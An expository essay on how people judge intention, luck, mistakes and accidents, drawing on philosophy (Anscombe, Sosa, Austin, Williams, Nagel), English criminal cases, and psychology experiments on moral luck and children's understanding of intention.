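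People's answers also depend on which description of the action the experimenter asks about. In *The Moral Dimension of Intentionality Judgments*, Malle gave students a story about Jake, who fires a rifle at a target. In one version he is an expert with steady hands. In the other his hand slips and the bullet bounces off a post but still hits the bull's-eye. In the first version, 90% of the students said he hit the bull's-eye intentionally, compared with 30% in the second.

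Other students read that Jake shoots at his aunt for her money and, by luck, hits her in the heart. Malle asked one group whether Jake hit her heart intentionally, and 49% said yes. He asked another group whether Jake killed her intentionally, and everyone said yes. Moral disapproval may explain part of this difference. Malle also suggests that Jake may have meant only to shoot her in any way he could. The lucky shot would then carry out that unspecific intention, even though he did not successfully aim it at her heart. Malle had not yet tested this explanation by making the two intentions equally specific.

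A similar difference appears when nobody does anything wrong. In *The Know-How Solution to Kraemer's Puzzle*, Pavese and Henne describe a game-show contestant, Jane, who knows there is a car behind door three. She presses a button that opens one of ten doors at random, door three opens, and she wins the car. Opening door three and winning the car depend on the same stroke of luck, so they are equally likely.

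Pavese and Henne gave 843 people this story or one of three like it. On a scale from −50 to 50, average agreement that the agent intentionally achieved the end, such as winning the car, was −11. For the means, such as opening door three, it was −28. On average, people leaned towards rejecting both claims, but more strongly for the means.

Their explanation is that Jane seems to know how to win the car, by playing the game, but not how to open door three. Judgements about know-how showed the same pattern and statistically accounted for the difference. Experiments that changed what the agent knew gave less consistent evidence. The change had no significant effect on the pattern of judgements about intention in one experiment, but it did in another, which used a moral story. Quillien's theory offers a different explanation. Jane would have pressed the same button whichever door she wanted to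 open, so her desire to open door three made little difference.

### Whose standard counts?

So far, the standard of success has been the agent's own intention. Other people may have intentions for the same event, and these set further standards. Anscombe's shopper may have butter on the list from his wife but decide on the way to buy margarine. If he comes home with margarine, he has done what he intended but not what she asked.

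Now suppose that Mara works in a restaurant, and the owner wants the soup salted. Mara's intention determines whether she has succeeded in what she was trying to do, and the owner's intention determines whether she has done what she was employed to do. These two standards can give different results:

| | The soup is as the owner wants it | The soup is not as the owner wants it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara does what she intended** | She means to salt the soup, and salts it | She means to spoil the soup with sugar, and puts sugar in |
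| **Mara does not do what she intended** | She means to spoil the soup with sugar, but takes the salt by mistake | She means to salt the soup, but takes the sugar by mistake |

In both right-hand cases, the owner finds sugar in the soup, but Mara has failed by her own standard only if she took the wrong jar. Labelling the jars would prevent that mistake, but it would not stop her from spoiling the soup on purpose. In the bottom left case, the owner has no complaint about the soup, although Mara was trying to ruin it.

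The owner's standard becomes Mara's if she decides to do as the owner wishes, but not just because the owner employs her. It also matters whose action we are judging. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, discusses Anscombe's example of a man who directs the construction of a building he cannot see, purely by giving orders. On Özaltun's reading, the director is the agent who builds it, because he decides what to do next at each stage, while the workmen only carry and place the doors and pillars. But a workman also has narrower intentions of his own, such as to set a pillar upright, and he can succeed in this even if the director has ordered it put in the wrong place.

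A designer's intention sets a standard in much the same way, even for things that have no intentions. A screwdriver that bends on first use fails by its maker's standard, which is the only standard that applies. A trained gun dog, however, has goals of its own. If it eats the bird it was supposed to retrieve, it fails by its trainer's standard but gets what it wanted.

### Skilful beliefs

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), the American philosopher Ernest Sosa tries to explain true belief and successful action together by treating belief as a kind of performance. He compares it to an archer's shot, which is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill.

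A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back into the target. She shoots skilfully and hits the target, but her skill is not why she hits it.

Similarly, a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from a reliable ability such as good eyesight, and apt if it is true because of that ability. Sosa holds that apt belief is knowledge, or at least a basic kind of it. Luck therefore plays a similar role in knowledge and intentional action. Mara's belief about the time was true, but it was not knowledge, because the clock had stopped. The novice's dart hit the triple 20, but most people did not think he hit it intentionally.

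The word "because" raises the problem of the right way again. The archer's skill is one of the causes of her hit in the wind, since a poorly aimed arrow would have landed somewhere else. Sosa says that the success has to manifest the skill, but he relies on our ability to recognise when it does and does not analyse manifestation in simpler terms.

Another difficulty comes from a well-known example. A driver passing through a district full of fake barns happens to look at the only real one and believes that it is a barn. Her belief seems apt, because her eyesight leads her to the truth, but many philosophers deny that she knows it is a barn. Sosa says that she has the basic kind of knowledge but lacks a higher kind.

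The comparison with archery also assumes that beliefs have an aim, which Owens denies. Sosa can reply that a performance need not be intentional, since a heartbeat can succeed or fail at pumping blood. But an archer chooses her target and can switch to another, whereas nobody chooses in this way whether her beliefs aim at truth. The comparison therefore explains the role of luck better than it explains what sets the standard for success.

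### Explaining truth through success

Success semantics reverses the usual order of explanation by using successful action to explain what beliefs are about. The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1927 gave the example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with it. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that this is why the chicken's behaviour amounts to a belief that they are poisonous.

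J. T. Whyte developed this into a detailed theory in the 1990s. Its main idea, according to *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017), is that a state is a belief that P if it tends to combine with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if P were true. For example, a state in Mara's head makes her reach for the right-hand jar when she wants salt, and this gets her salt if the jar holds it. That makes the state a belief that the right-hand jar holds salt.

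The first difficulty is that success depends on much more than one belief. Mara can be right about the jar and still fail to salt the soup because she has mistaken a pan of dishwater for the soup. She also needs the salt to fall when she tips the spoon, but her belief about the jar is not a belief about gravity. Shojaeenejad responds by starting with whole sets of beliefs. He also adopts the philosopher Bence Nanay's proposal that an accurate belief makes success more probable but does not guarantee it.

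The theory may also be circular. It explains what a belief is about by saying which desires the belief would help to fulfil, so it needs an account of what desires are about. The obvious account is that a desire for something tends to make people do what would bring it about if their beliefs were true, but this account relies on beliefs again.

Whyte tried to break the circle by starting with simple desires. On his view, a desire is for whatever would make it go away and strengthen the tendency to act in the same way next time. However, a convincing fake can do both. If someone wants chocolate and eats a substitute with exactly the same taste, smell and crunch, her desire goes away and she will look in the same cupboard tomorrow, but she did not get chocolate.

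Shojaeenejad therefore starts with desires for experiences, such as a taste like chocolate, which the fake does provide. He uses these desires to explain a first set of beliefs, uses those beliefs to explain more complex desires, and so on. This avoids the problem of the fake, but the theory then has to build from desires for tastes and feelings to beliefs about distant or abstract matters, which may have little to do with anything the person does.

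Success semantics also has to be about what tends to happen, because a single success can result from errors that cancel out. Suppose Mara wants to please a guest who, unknown to her, likes his soup sweet. She falsely believes that he wants it salted and that the left-hand jar, which holds sugar, holds salt. She adds sugar from that jar by mistake, and the guest likes the soup enough to ask for a second bowl.

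## How do people judge accidents and mistakes?

If the guest had hated the soup, Mara would have apologised and said she put the sugar in by mistake. She might also have said "by accident", because people making excuses tend to use the two phrases interchangeably. J. L. Austin thought they mean quite different things, and illustrated the difference with two short stories in a footnote to *A Plea for Excuses* (1956).

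### Two dead donkeys

Austin imagines a man whose donkey grazes in the same field as his neighbour's. The man takes a dislike to his donkey and goes out to shoot it. He aims at a donkey, fires and kills it, then sees that it is his neighbour's. In a second version, he aims at his own donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he shoots his neighbour's instead. Austin asks what the man should say on his neighbour's doorstep in each case, and leaves his readers to answer. The natural answer is that he shot the donkey by mistake in the first case and by accident in the second.

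Austin's "by accident" is narrower than the everyday word "accident", which can cover any outcome someone causes without meaning to. In the everyday sense, both donkeys died by accident.

The two stories correspond to Anscombe's contrast between a mistake in judgment and a mistake in performance. The man who takes his neighbour's donkey for his own makes a mistake in judgment. He hits the animal he is aiming at, and his failure comes from his false belief about whose it is. When the donkeys move, he makes a mistake in performance, because he is right about which donkey is his but shoots the other one. In Frost's terms, hitting the neighbour's donkey rules out what he had in mind to do with that shot.

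The match is not perfect, because the man presumably also had a false belief. He assumed that the donkeys would stand still for another second, though he was not wrong about which donkey was which. A twitch of his finger that spoiled his aim would be a clearer example of a mistake in performance. Rudrum (2013), in *Shooting a donkey*, tests Austin's distinction on Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, in which a fatal accident leads to a mistake that shapes the rest of the plot. He concludes that these events both challenge and vindicate the distinction.

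Austin was interested in excuses because they show where an action broke down. His list of the stages of acting includes taking in information, planning, and controlling the execution. The man who confuses the donkeys goes wrong in taking in information, while the man with the twitching finger loses control of the execution. Austin warned that few excuses clear a person completely. Someone who has broken a friend's dish may have no better defence than clumsiness, which is itself a fault. The neighbour could likewise answer either story by saying that a careful man looks closely before he shoots and doesn't fire when another animal might step in the way.

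### What courts do with these cases

Austin recommended the law as a source of examples, because courts have to decide cases stranger than most people could invent. For many crimes, the prosecution has to prove *mens rea*, or a guilty mind. Young and Saxe (2011) point out that intent can make the difference between murder and manslaughter.

Gladstone Williams saw a man struggling with a youth in the street and punched the man to protect the youth. The man had in fact just seen the youth rob a woman and was trying to hold him. In 1983 the English Court of Appeal quashed Williams's conviction for assault, ruling that a jury must judge a mistaken defendant on the facts as he honestly believed them to be. The belief does not have to be reasonable, although a jury may doubt that anyone sincerely held a very unreasonable one.

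The leading case on accidents dates from 1874, when a man called Pembliton, who had been fighting outside a pub, threw a stone at his opponents, missed and broke a window. The judges quashed his conviction for maliciously damaging the window because the jury had found that he meant to hit the people, not break the glass. In 1886, however, a court upheld the conviction of a man called Latimer, who swung his belt at one person and wounded another. Under English law, an intention to injure one person counts as an intention to injure whoever is actually hurt, but not as an intention to damage property.

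An attempt can be a crime even when it could never have succeeded. Pyare Shivpuri admitted handling a package that he believed contained illegal drugs, but it contained harmless vegetable matter. In 1986 the House of Lords upheld his conviction for an attempted drugs offence. The courts judged Shivpuri, like Williams, on the facts as he believed them to be, but Shivpuri's false belief made him guilty instead of excusing him.

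The outcome still affects the sentence. In England, a judge must give a murderer a life sentence but can give a shorter one for attempted murder, even though the attempted murderer may have had the same intention and failed only because of poor aim.

### Moral luck

Cushman (2008) introduces the problem in *Crime and punishment* with two drunk drivers. Hal and Peter leave the same bar and lose control on the same icy roads while driving home. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits a girl playing in the snow. As Cushman describes Massachusetts law, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter would face two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Their behaviour seems equally wrong, but it also seems absurd to fine Peter $250 or to imprison Hal.

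The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976. People ordinarily accept that nobody deserves blame for what is outside his control, and Peter had no control over whether a child was in the road. But Nagel argued that people do not fully control their temperaments or the temptations they meet either, so applying this principle strictly might leave nothing for which to hold anybody responsible.

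Williams was more interested in how people who cause harm by accident see themselves. He imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called "agent-regret", which no bystander feels, however sorry they are, and people would think less of him if he did not feel it. Agent-regret differs from guilt, and other people can expect it of the driver without blaming him. Some of what looks like blame for bad luck may therefore be an expectation that whoever caused the harm will apologise or try to make up for it.

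### Varying belief, desire and outcome separately

Cushman tested whether ordinary people share the divided reaction to Hal and Peter. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds it. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand or only to weld the metal, whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn the hand or thinks it won't, and whether her partner is burned or happens to let go in time. This gives eight versions, and Cushman varied seven other stories in the same way. Each participant read one version of each story.

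Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, how permissible or forbidden it was, how much blame the agent deserved, or how much punishment the agent deserved. Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
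| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether anyone came to harm made almost no difference to how wrong people thought the behaviour was, but a considerable difference to blame and punishment. The outcome mattered almost as much for punishment as for blame. The result for blame might only reflect an ambiguity in the word, since people can blame a cancelled picnic on the rain without meaning that the rain did anything immoral, but "punishment" has no such second meaning.

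For all four questions, beliefs mattered more than desires. Cushman thinks this is intuitive. Someone who serves a guest a cake he believes is poisonous acts wrongly even if he has no wish to harm the guest, but someone who merely hopes the cake is poisonous, without believing it, does nothing wrong by serving it. The stories may not fully separate beliefs from desires, though, because a reader who learns that Jenny expects to burn her partner may conclude that she wants to.

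When Jenny burns her partner without expecting or wanting to, she has misjudged how the metal will behave. Her mistake is like that of the man who confuses the donkeys. Psychologists usually call such cases "accidental harm", but Cushman's results are about mistakes of belief. They do not show how people would judge Jenny if her hand had slipped.

### Harm from another cause

Cushman's participants blamed people who tried to cause harm and failed, and they assigned slight blame for harm that nobody intended or foresaw. Psychologists had often assumed that people consider someone's intentions only after deciding that she caused harm, which would mean that failed attempts attract no blame.

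In a further experiment, Cushman changed the harmless versions of the stories. Jenny's partner still lets go of the metal in time, but then burns himself by picking up a different piece of hot metal. Jenny has done exactly what she did before, but people assigned her less blame and punishment than when nobody was burned. Whether the agent caused the harm now explained 56% of the variation in blame, but only 6% of the variation in judgments of wrongness.

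Cushman repeated the test with a story about two runners. Brown believes that his rival, Smith, is fatally allergic to poppy seeds and sprinkles some on Smith's salad, but Smith has no such allergy. In one version Smith is unharmed. In the other he dies because the salad contains hazelnuts, which Brown had nothing to do with. With 200 people reading each version, 19.5% assigned Brown no prison time when Smith lived, compared with 34.5% when he died. In a second sample of 100 people per version, the figures were 16% and 45%. Among those who did want to imprison Brown, the length of the sentence did not differ significantly between versions.

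Cushman's explanation is that people judge in two ways at once. They look for whoever caused a harm, and they also examine the mental state behind an action. When Smith dies of the hazelnuts, people looking for the cause find something other than Brown, and some never consider his intentions. When nobody is hurt, there is no cause to look for, so they consider only what Brown was trying to do.

This fits the otherwise strange result that Brown is judged less harshly if his victim dies. But the runners experiment used only one pair of stories, as Cushman acknowledges. The printed text of the fatal version also says that Brown, rather than his victim, has the hazelnut allergy, which is presumably a mistake. If participants read the text with this error, some may just have been confused.

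Martin and Cushman (2016) raise a related possibility about people who cannot control what they do. Observers might excuse these people because they don't seem to have caused the harm, rather than because they had no bad intention. Martin and Cushman admit that this explanation is less appealing at first, since people readily see lifeless objects as causes.

### Punishing a roll of the dice

In these experiments, people said what they would do to imaginary offenders, but Cushman, Dreber, Wang and Costa used real money in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (2009). One player divides $10 between herself and a second player by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. One die will probably produce a selfish division, another a fair one, and the third a generous one. But each die can produce any of the three results, so a player who chooses the fair die may still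 end up with most of the money.

The second player sees which die she chose and how it landed. He can then add to her winnings or take money away. He knows from her choice of die what she was aiming at, so if he cared only about intentions, he could ignore the roll.

The result of the roll had a substantial effect on how much the second players gave or took away, and they punished first players for selfish results that the die had made unlikely. The choice of die also mattered, especially when the first player chose the selfish one. Control conditions suggested that people punish an unlucky roll when the first player has at least some control over the division. Everyone in the game knew what had happened and whether the first player meant it, so misreading her aim is unlikely to explain the punishment.

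### Poison in the sugar

Young, Cushman, Hauser and Saxe (2007) scanned people's brains while they judged stories in which a false belief could make the outcome differ from what the character intended. In one, Grace is visiting a chemical plant with a friend who asks for sugar in her coffee. Grace finds some white powder and puts it in. Depending on the version, she believes the powder is sugar or believes it is poison, and it is in fact either sugar or poison. The four combinations are an ordinary cup of coffee, a murder, an innocent poisoning and a failed murder attempt.

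People relied heavily on what Grace believed. They condemned her for serving sugar that she thought was poison, and a brain region associated with thinking about other people's beliefs responded most strongly to such failed attempts. In later experiments with small groups, Young and other colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity in this region, and participants judged failed attempts more permissible than they otherwise did.

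Cushman reports that Young and colleagues found signs of mental conflict in the brain specifically for accidental harm, such as the innocent poisoning. He takes this as evidence for his two ways of judging, which predict a conflict here because Grace caused the harm but her belief excuses her. However, a brain scan cannot show which considerations were in conflict.

A false belief does not excuse every kind of wrong equally. Young and Saxe doubt that intent matters in the same way for all moral judgments, and *The ontogeny of intent-based normative judgments* (Proft and Rakoczy, 2019) cites their work as part of the evidence that adults give intent more weight when judging harm than when judging violations of rules about purity or disgust. This may help explain why Oedipus's ignorance does little to make his marriage to his mother less horrifying.

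### Judging the lucky and the unlucky together

Anyone who reads about both Hal and Peter can see that they did the same thing. Cushman's participants could not compare the two versions of a story, because each read only one. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery examined what difference this makes.

When Kneer and Machery gave people only the lucky or only the unlucky case, the outcome affected judgments of wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment. When they gave each person both cases, the great majority judged the two agents equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong. Judgments of punishment remained more sensitive to the outcome than the others. Kneer and Machery conclude that on reflection most people do not have the conflicting intuitions about blame that make moral luck a puzzle.

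They also explain why people who see only one case judge it by its outcome. Someone who reads that a child has died tends to think the accident was likely all along and that the agent was careless to risk it. Similarly, Proft and Rakoczy report that in earlier work by Young and colleagues, adults blamed an unlucky agent mostly for negligence rather than for the bad outcome itself.

This is a problem for Cushman's pairing of blame with punishment, since judgments of the two followed different patterns when people could compare the cases. However, people who see the cases together may also notice what the experimenter has changed and give matching answers to seem consistent. Even if their answers are sincere, most judgments in ordinary life resemble the experiments with one case, as when a magistrate judges Peter without Hal's case for comparison.

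### When children forgive a mistake

In the 1930s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that children first judge actions by their results and only later by the intentions behind them. Later researchers have documented this change extensively. But Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) call its psychological basis "still poorly understood", and it is not clear whether children's moral concepts change or whether they get better at working out what other people think.

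Melanie Killen and colleagues (2011) told children aged three to eight about a boy who, while helping his teacher clear the tables, throws away a paper bag without knowing that it contains another child's cupcake. *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children* (Ochoa, Rodini and Moses, 2022) reports that children who did not understand that the boy had a false belief were more likely to think he meant badly and to want him punished. Most of the five-year-olds understood his belief but still rated his intentions as only neutral. Children did not commonly say that he meant well until they were seven or eight.

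The boy's mistake is like that of the man who confuses the donkeys. Proft and Rakoczy compared such mistakes with failures in carrying out an action. In one of their stories, Grandma's flowers need fertiliser from a yellow box, but Lisa, Kathrin and Maja each kill them with blue fertiliser. Lisa uses it on purpose. Kathrin means to use the yellow fertiliser, but she trips against the shelf and knocks the blue fertiliser onto the flowers. Maja uses a yellow box without knowing that it contains the blue fertiliser.

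Proft and Rakoczy tested 70 five-year-olds, 70 seven-year-olds and 48 adults. Each participant compared a deliberate wrongdoer with either someone who acted on a false belief or someone who tripped, rating how wrong the action was, how mean the person was and how much punishment she deserved. Adults excused the false belief about as much as the trip, but children of both ages excused the trip more. The five-year-olds did not reliably distinguish between the deliberate wrongdoer and the person with the false belief. They rated the deliberate wrongdoer only 0.67 points worse on average, where the difference could range from −9 to 9.

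All age groups gave less weight to what the person meant when she had only broken an arbitrary rule, such as a rule that a picture of an elephant must be painted blue. Proft and Rakoczy compare this with chess, where a player who moves her king two squares has made an illegal move even if she has never learnt the rules. The criticism concerns the move, regardless of why she made it.

Children find it harder to excuse a false belief than a trip. Proft and Rakoczy suggest that this is because the false belief requires an extra step of reasoning. A child can see from Kathrin's trip that she did not act on purpose. Maja pours the fertiliser on purpose, so the child has to work out from her false belief that she did not mean to kill the flowers, and then use this to judge her.

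To test this, they first asked 32 other five-year-olds only whether each girl had done it intentionally. Over two stories, the children said yes an average of 1.31 times for the deliberate wrongdoer and 0.66 times for the girl with the false belief. The children could therefore manage the first step, judging intention, though not very reliably.

The researchers then asked another 74 five-year-olds for moral judgments. One group first had to say whether each girl had acted intentionally, and the experimenter corrected any wrong answers. These children excused the false belief significantly more than children who had not been asked, and about as much as other children excused the trip. They also gave the mistaken girl more stickers, an average of 1.75 out of a possible 2, compared with 1.35 from children who were not asked.

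This is good evidence that five-year-olds can treat a false belief as an excuse, but weaker evidence about what normally stops them. The experimenter broke the reasoning into steps, and also told children who got the first step wrong that the girl had not done it intentionally. This may have suggested to them that the point was important. Proft and Rakoczy mention limited working memory and difficulty in ignoring a bad result as possible causes, but say their experiments cannot distinguish between them.

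Ochoa and colleagues found that simplifying a task helps children with some judgments more than others. In their stories, a boy wants to give his friend a kitten or a skunk, but the animals may have changed places without his knowing. With a simpler task, four-year-olds who understood the boy's false belief could judge whether he meant well, but they still had trouble deciding whether he should get a treat or a time-out. When asked to justify such decisions, adults mentioned what the boy thought or wanted in 88% of their answers, while children who understood false beliefs did so in 39%.

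According to Ochoa and colleagues, this difficulty with punishment supports the argument by Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues that children start to consider intent because their moral concepts change, not because they understand other minds better. In the study by Cushman and colleagues, children began to consider intent at around five when judging wrongness, but only between six and eight when judging punishment.

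### Reading the aim from the damage

Most of these stories state what the agent believed or wanted. Outside the laboratory, observers usually have to infer this, and they often see the damage first. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, describes a possible "backwards inference", in which the outcome shapes what people conclude about the agent's mind.

Such an inference can be reasonable. People often get what they are trying for, so sugar in the soup is some evidence that the cook wanted it there. The inference goes wrong when the outcome depends on something the agent neither controlled nor knew about. The girl's presence in the snow is no evidence of what Peter was aiming at, because he would have driven in the same way if she had stayed indoors. Kneer and Machery's participants seem to have made this kind of error about carelessness, and Killen's younger children made it about the boy's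 intentions.

Adults are also more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good. Joshua Knobe (2003) asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and says that he does not care at all about the environment. In one version he knows that the programme will harm the environment, and in the other he knows that it will help. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said that he harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally.

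The detective who watches Mara could be misled in the same way. Suppose she puts sugar in the soup, and the bowl goes to a critic whose review ruins the restaurant's owner. The detective may then suspect sabotage, even though Mara didn't know who would eat the soup. He can check his suspicion by asking what he would have concluded about her if the same bowl had gone to the guest who likes his soup sweet.

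## How do experiments with people separate what was meant from what happened?

While the detective can only imagine a different guest eating the soup, psychologists can stage both dinners with one difference between them and see whether people's answers about the cook change. They mostly test children, who still make mistakes about other people's minds, because the pattern of those mistakes shows how the children reach their answers. If an adult gets every question right, the answers alone don't show which method the adult used.

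### Where will she look?

The logic of these experiments comes from research on belief. In the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, a child watches a girl put a toy in one of two boxes and leave. After the girl has left, the child sees somebody move the toy to the other box. The child then says where the girl will look for her toy.

The child will say the new box if she thinks about where the toy is, and the old box if she thinks about where the girl believes it is, so the experimenter can tell from her answer which of the two she was thinking about. If the toy had not been moved, both ways of thinking would have led to the same box, and even a child with no idea that people can be wrong would have given the right answer.

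The same applies to Mara's jars. While the salt is where she thinks it is, anyone who knows which jar holds it can predict which one she will take when she wants salt, without considering her beliefs. If her brother has swapped the jars without her knowing, only someone who considers what she believes will predict that she takes the sugar.

Children generally pass from about the age of four. But with only two boxes, a child might pass without thinking about belief. The child might reason that the girl didn't see the move, so the girl doesn't know where the toy is and will therefore choose the wrong box, which is the old one.

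Researchers add a true-belief control to catch children who simply assume that anyone who has been out of the room will go wrong. For example, the girl goes away and comes back, but nobody touches the toy. A child who makes that assumption will say that she'll look in the empty box. Many four- and five-year-olds fail true-belief versions, and some psychologists conclude that children don't understand belief until after six. Alternatively, the question may be too easy. When the answer is obvious, a child may suspect that the adult means something else. Proft, Schünemann and Rakoczy (2019), in *Children's understanding of the aspectuality of intentions*, left the most obvious questions out of their experiment for this reason.

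### Failed attempts and "Whoops!"

A similar test for intention needs a case in which what someone meant to do differs from what happened, and the simplest is a failed attempt. In 1995 Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something with a toy. In one case the adult tried to pull a small dumbbell apart, but his hand slipped off the end. The infants never saw the dumbbell come apart, but when they got it themselves, they tended to pull it apart rather than copy the slip.

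Huang and colleagues objected that the toys themselves may suggest the unfinished action. An adult who tugs at the ends of a dumbbell draws attention to the ends, and an infant who takes hold of both may well pull, whatever she thinks the adult wanted. But Meltzoff had also shown infants a mechanical device that traced the same movements, and they did not complete the action, so the toy and the movement are not enough by themselves to prompt it. However, infants may be less inclined to join in with a machine, which would explain the difference without assuming that they think about intentions.

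Other experiments with infants avoid the problem of the suggestive toy. *Children's understanding of intentional vs. non-intentional action* (Colle, Mate and colleagues, 2007) describes one by Behne and colleagues (2005) in which an adult holds up a toy but doesn't give it to the infant, either because she is unwilling or because she tries and fails. Infants of 9 to 18 months were impatient when the adult was unwilling but not when she was trying. Six-month-olds showed no such difference.

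Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) used accidents instead of failures. An adult did something with an object and said either "There!", as if she had meant to do it, or "Whoops!", as if she had not. Infants of 14 to 18 months copied the "There!" actions more readily. Since the adult completed the action in both cases, the infants could not have been judging by the result. But they may have learnt only that "Whoops!" goes with actions that aren't worth copying, without understanding that the adult had meant to do something else.

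Colle and colleagues removed such cues by filming 15 pairs of short scenes that had no speech and did not show the actors' faces. In each pair, an actor did the same thing once on purpose and once by accident, such as knocking the pieces off a chessboard, and the result was the same both times. After each scene, the experimenter asked whether the person did it on purpose.

In a study by Colle and colleagues, twenty five-year-olds correctly judged 91% of the deliberate actions and 67% of the accidents. Twenty three-year-olds correctly judged 78% of the deliberate actions but fewer than a quarter of the accidents, because they said "on purpose" about equally often whether the action was deliberate or not. If the researchers had filmed only deliberate actions, the three-year-olds would have appeared to understand them fairly well.

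Three-year-olds fail at something infants can do, but the tasks differed. The infants could use an adult's voice or efforts and only had to react, whereas the three-year-olds had to make a judgement from body movements alone. Colle and colleagues found the same bias with a non-verbal version of the task, so the wording of the question is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Matching results to wishes

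Three-year-olds are much better at recognising that an accident wasn't intended when they didn't want the result. In a 1980 study by Thomas Shultz and colleagues, children reached for an object while wearing lenses that shifted their view sideways, so they touched the wrong one. Even three- and four-year-olds said they had not "meant to" do this.

A child can correctly say whether she meant to do something by comparing what she got with what she wanted. If she wanted one object but touched another, she can say she didn't mean to without distinguishing between intending and wanting. This shortcut works in everyday life because people mostly intend what they want. It also works for failed attempts, because someone who fails usually gets neither what she intended nor what she wanted. Failed attempts therefore let experimenters separate intention from outcome, but not from desire.

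*Understanding Intention in normal development and in autism* (Phillips, Baron-Cohen and Rutter, 1998) separated what was meant from what happened by adding prizes to a shooting game that Shultz had used. A child fires at coloured cans, some of which contain a sweet or a raisin. She wants a prize and intends to hit a particular can, but she can hit that can and find it empty, or win a prize by hitting a different one.

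| | **Got what was wanted** | **Did not get what was wanted** |
|---|---|---|
| **Did what was intended** | Planned success: she hits the red can she aimed at, and it holds a prize | Unrewarded success: she hits the red can she aimed at, but it is empty |
| **Did not do what was intended** | Lucky success: she aims at the red can and hits the yellow one, which holds a prize | Failed attempt: she aims at the red can and hits the yellow one, which is empty |

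Suppose that after each shot the experimenter asks which colour the child meant to shoot. A child who doesn't understand the question might name whichever can fell. Or she might go by the prize, naming the can that fell if she won something and another can if she did not. These shortcuts produce different errors:

| How the child answers | Planned success | Unrewarded success | Lucky success | Failed attempt |
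|---|---|---|---|---|
| By what happened | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| By whether she got what she wanted | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| By what she intended | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Children who go by what happened, by their wishes or by their intentions all get a planned success right. Only the child who goes by what happened gets a failed attempt wrong. The two mixed cases, unrewarded success and lucky success, are enough to tell all three apart. A child who goes by what happened gets only the unrewarded success right, one who goes by her wishes gets neither right, and one who goes by her intention gets both right.

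### Prizes in the wrong can

These experiments only work if the experimenter knows what the child intended before the result comes in. Phillips and colleagues had each child choose a colour and put a card of that colour in front of her, where it stayed until she had answered. The gun was a converted water pistol, and the experimenter secretly controlled which can fell. Even adults did not notice that the game was rigged. Each child had four turns of each of the four kinds.

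When the children hit the can they had chosen and won a prize, four-year-olds were as accurate as five-year-olds. When they hit it and found it empty, the four-year-olds did worse, although the card was still in front of them. They also did worse than five-year-olds when they hit the wrong can, whether or not it held a prize, which made no significant difference here. If wishes were all that mattered, the four-year-olds should have found the failed attempts easy.

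Only 17% of the four-year-olds passed the intention test, while 77% passed the false-belief tasks. Of the 17 children who passed the false-belief tasks, 14 failed the intention test, and nobody did the reverse. Phillips and colleagues still thought the four-year-olds had done relatively well overall, so the low pass rate is not evidence that they were all guessing.

The experiment also included young people with autism and a comparison group with learning disabilities and similar language ability. The two groups did about equally well after hits, but the group with autism did worse after misses. This could mean they had trouble understanding intention. Phillips and colleagues point out that it could also mean they had trouble monitoring their own actions, since someone who loses track of what she did will struggle to compare it with what she meant to do.

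In Schult (2002), children aged three to five threw beanbags at coloured buckets, some with a picture inside that won them a prize. They named their target before each throw. Children of all ages could say afterwards which bucket they had tried to hit if they had hit it and won, or missed it and lost. But when they hit the wrong bucket and won anyway, three-year-olds and some four-year-olds said they had been aiming at that bucket. They found this harder than hitting the right bucket and winning nothing, whereas four-year-olds in the shooting game had particular trouble when the can was empty.

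Liao and colleagues suggest reasons to distrust both results. In the shooting game, a child who found her can empty might have said she meant another colour because she hoped the experimenter would give her the prize. "Mean" may also be a less familiar word to young children than "try". Hitting a bucket with a beanbag is hard, so a child who sometimes misses them all may be trying to hit any bucket as well as the one she named, which would make her "wrong" answer partly true.

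They therefore designed two games that need no skill. In one, a child drops a ball into one of two holes in a box, and the ball opens the door directly below. One door has a sticker behind it. After several ordinary turns, the experimenter secretly opens a diagonal passage, and the ball comes out at the other door. In the other game, the child lowers a toy puppy into one of two rooms, and a hidden magnet can pull it into the wrong one. The children did not know that either thing could happen, so they could not have intended it.

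The experimenter asked participants which door they had tried to open, or which room they had tried to send the puppy to. The table gives average scores out of 2, where guessing would average 1. The six-year-olds took part in a second experiment, which left out planned successes.

| | Planned success | Unrewarded success | Lucky success | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.53 |
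| Five-year-olds | 1.88 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| Six-year-olds | – | 1.73 | 1.63 | 1.81 |

After a lucky success, most four-year-olds said they had been trying to open the door that gave them the sticker. After an unrewarded success, they denied having tried to do what they had just done deliberately about half the time (a score of 1.00). Liao and colleagues put this more strongly in their summary, as if four-year-olds in general denied it. Most six-year-olds answered correctly in both cases.

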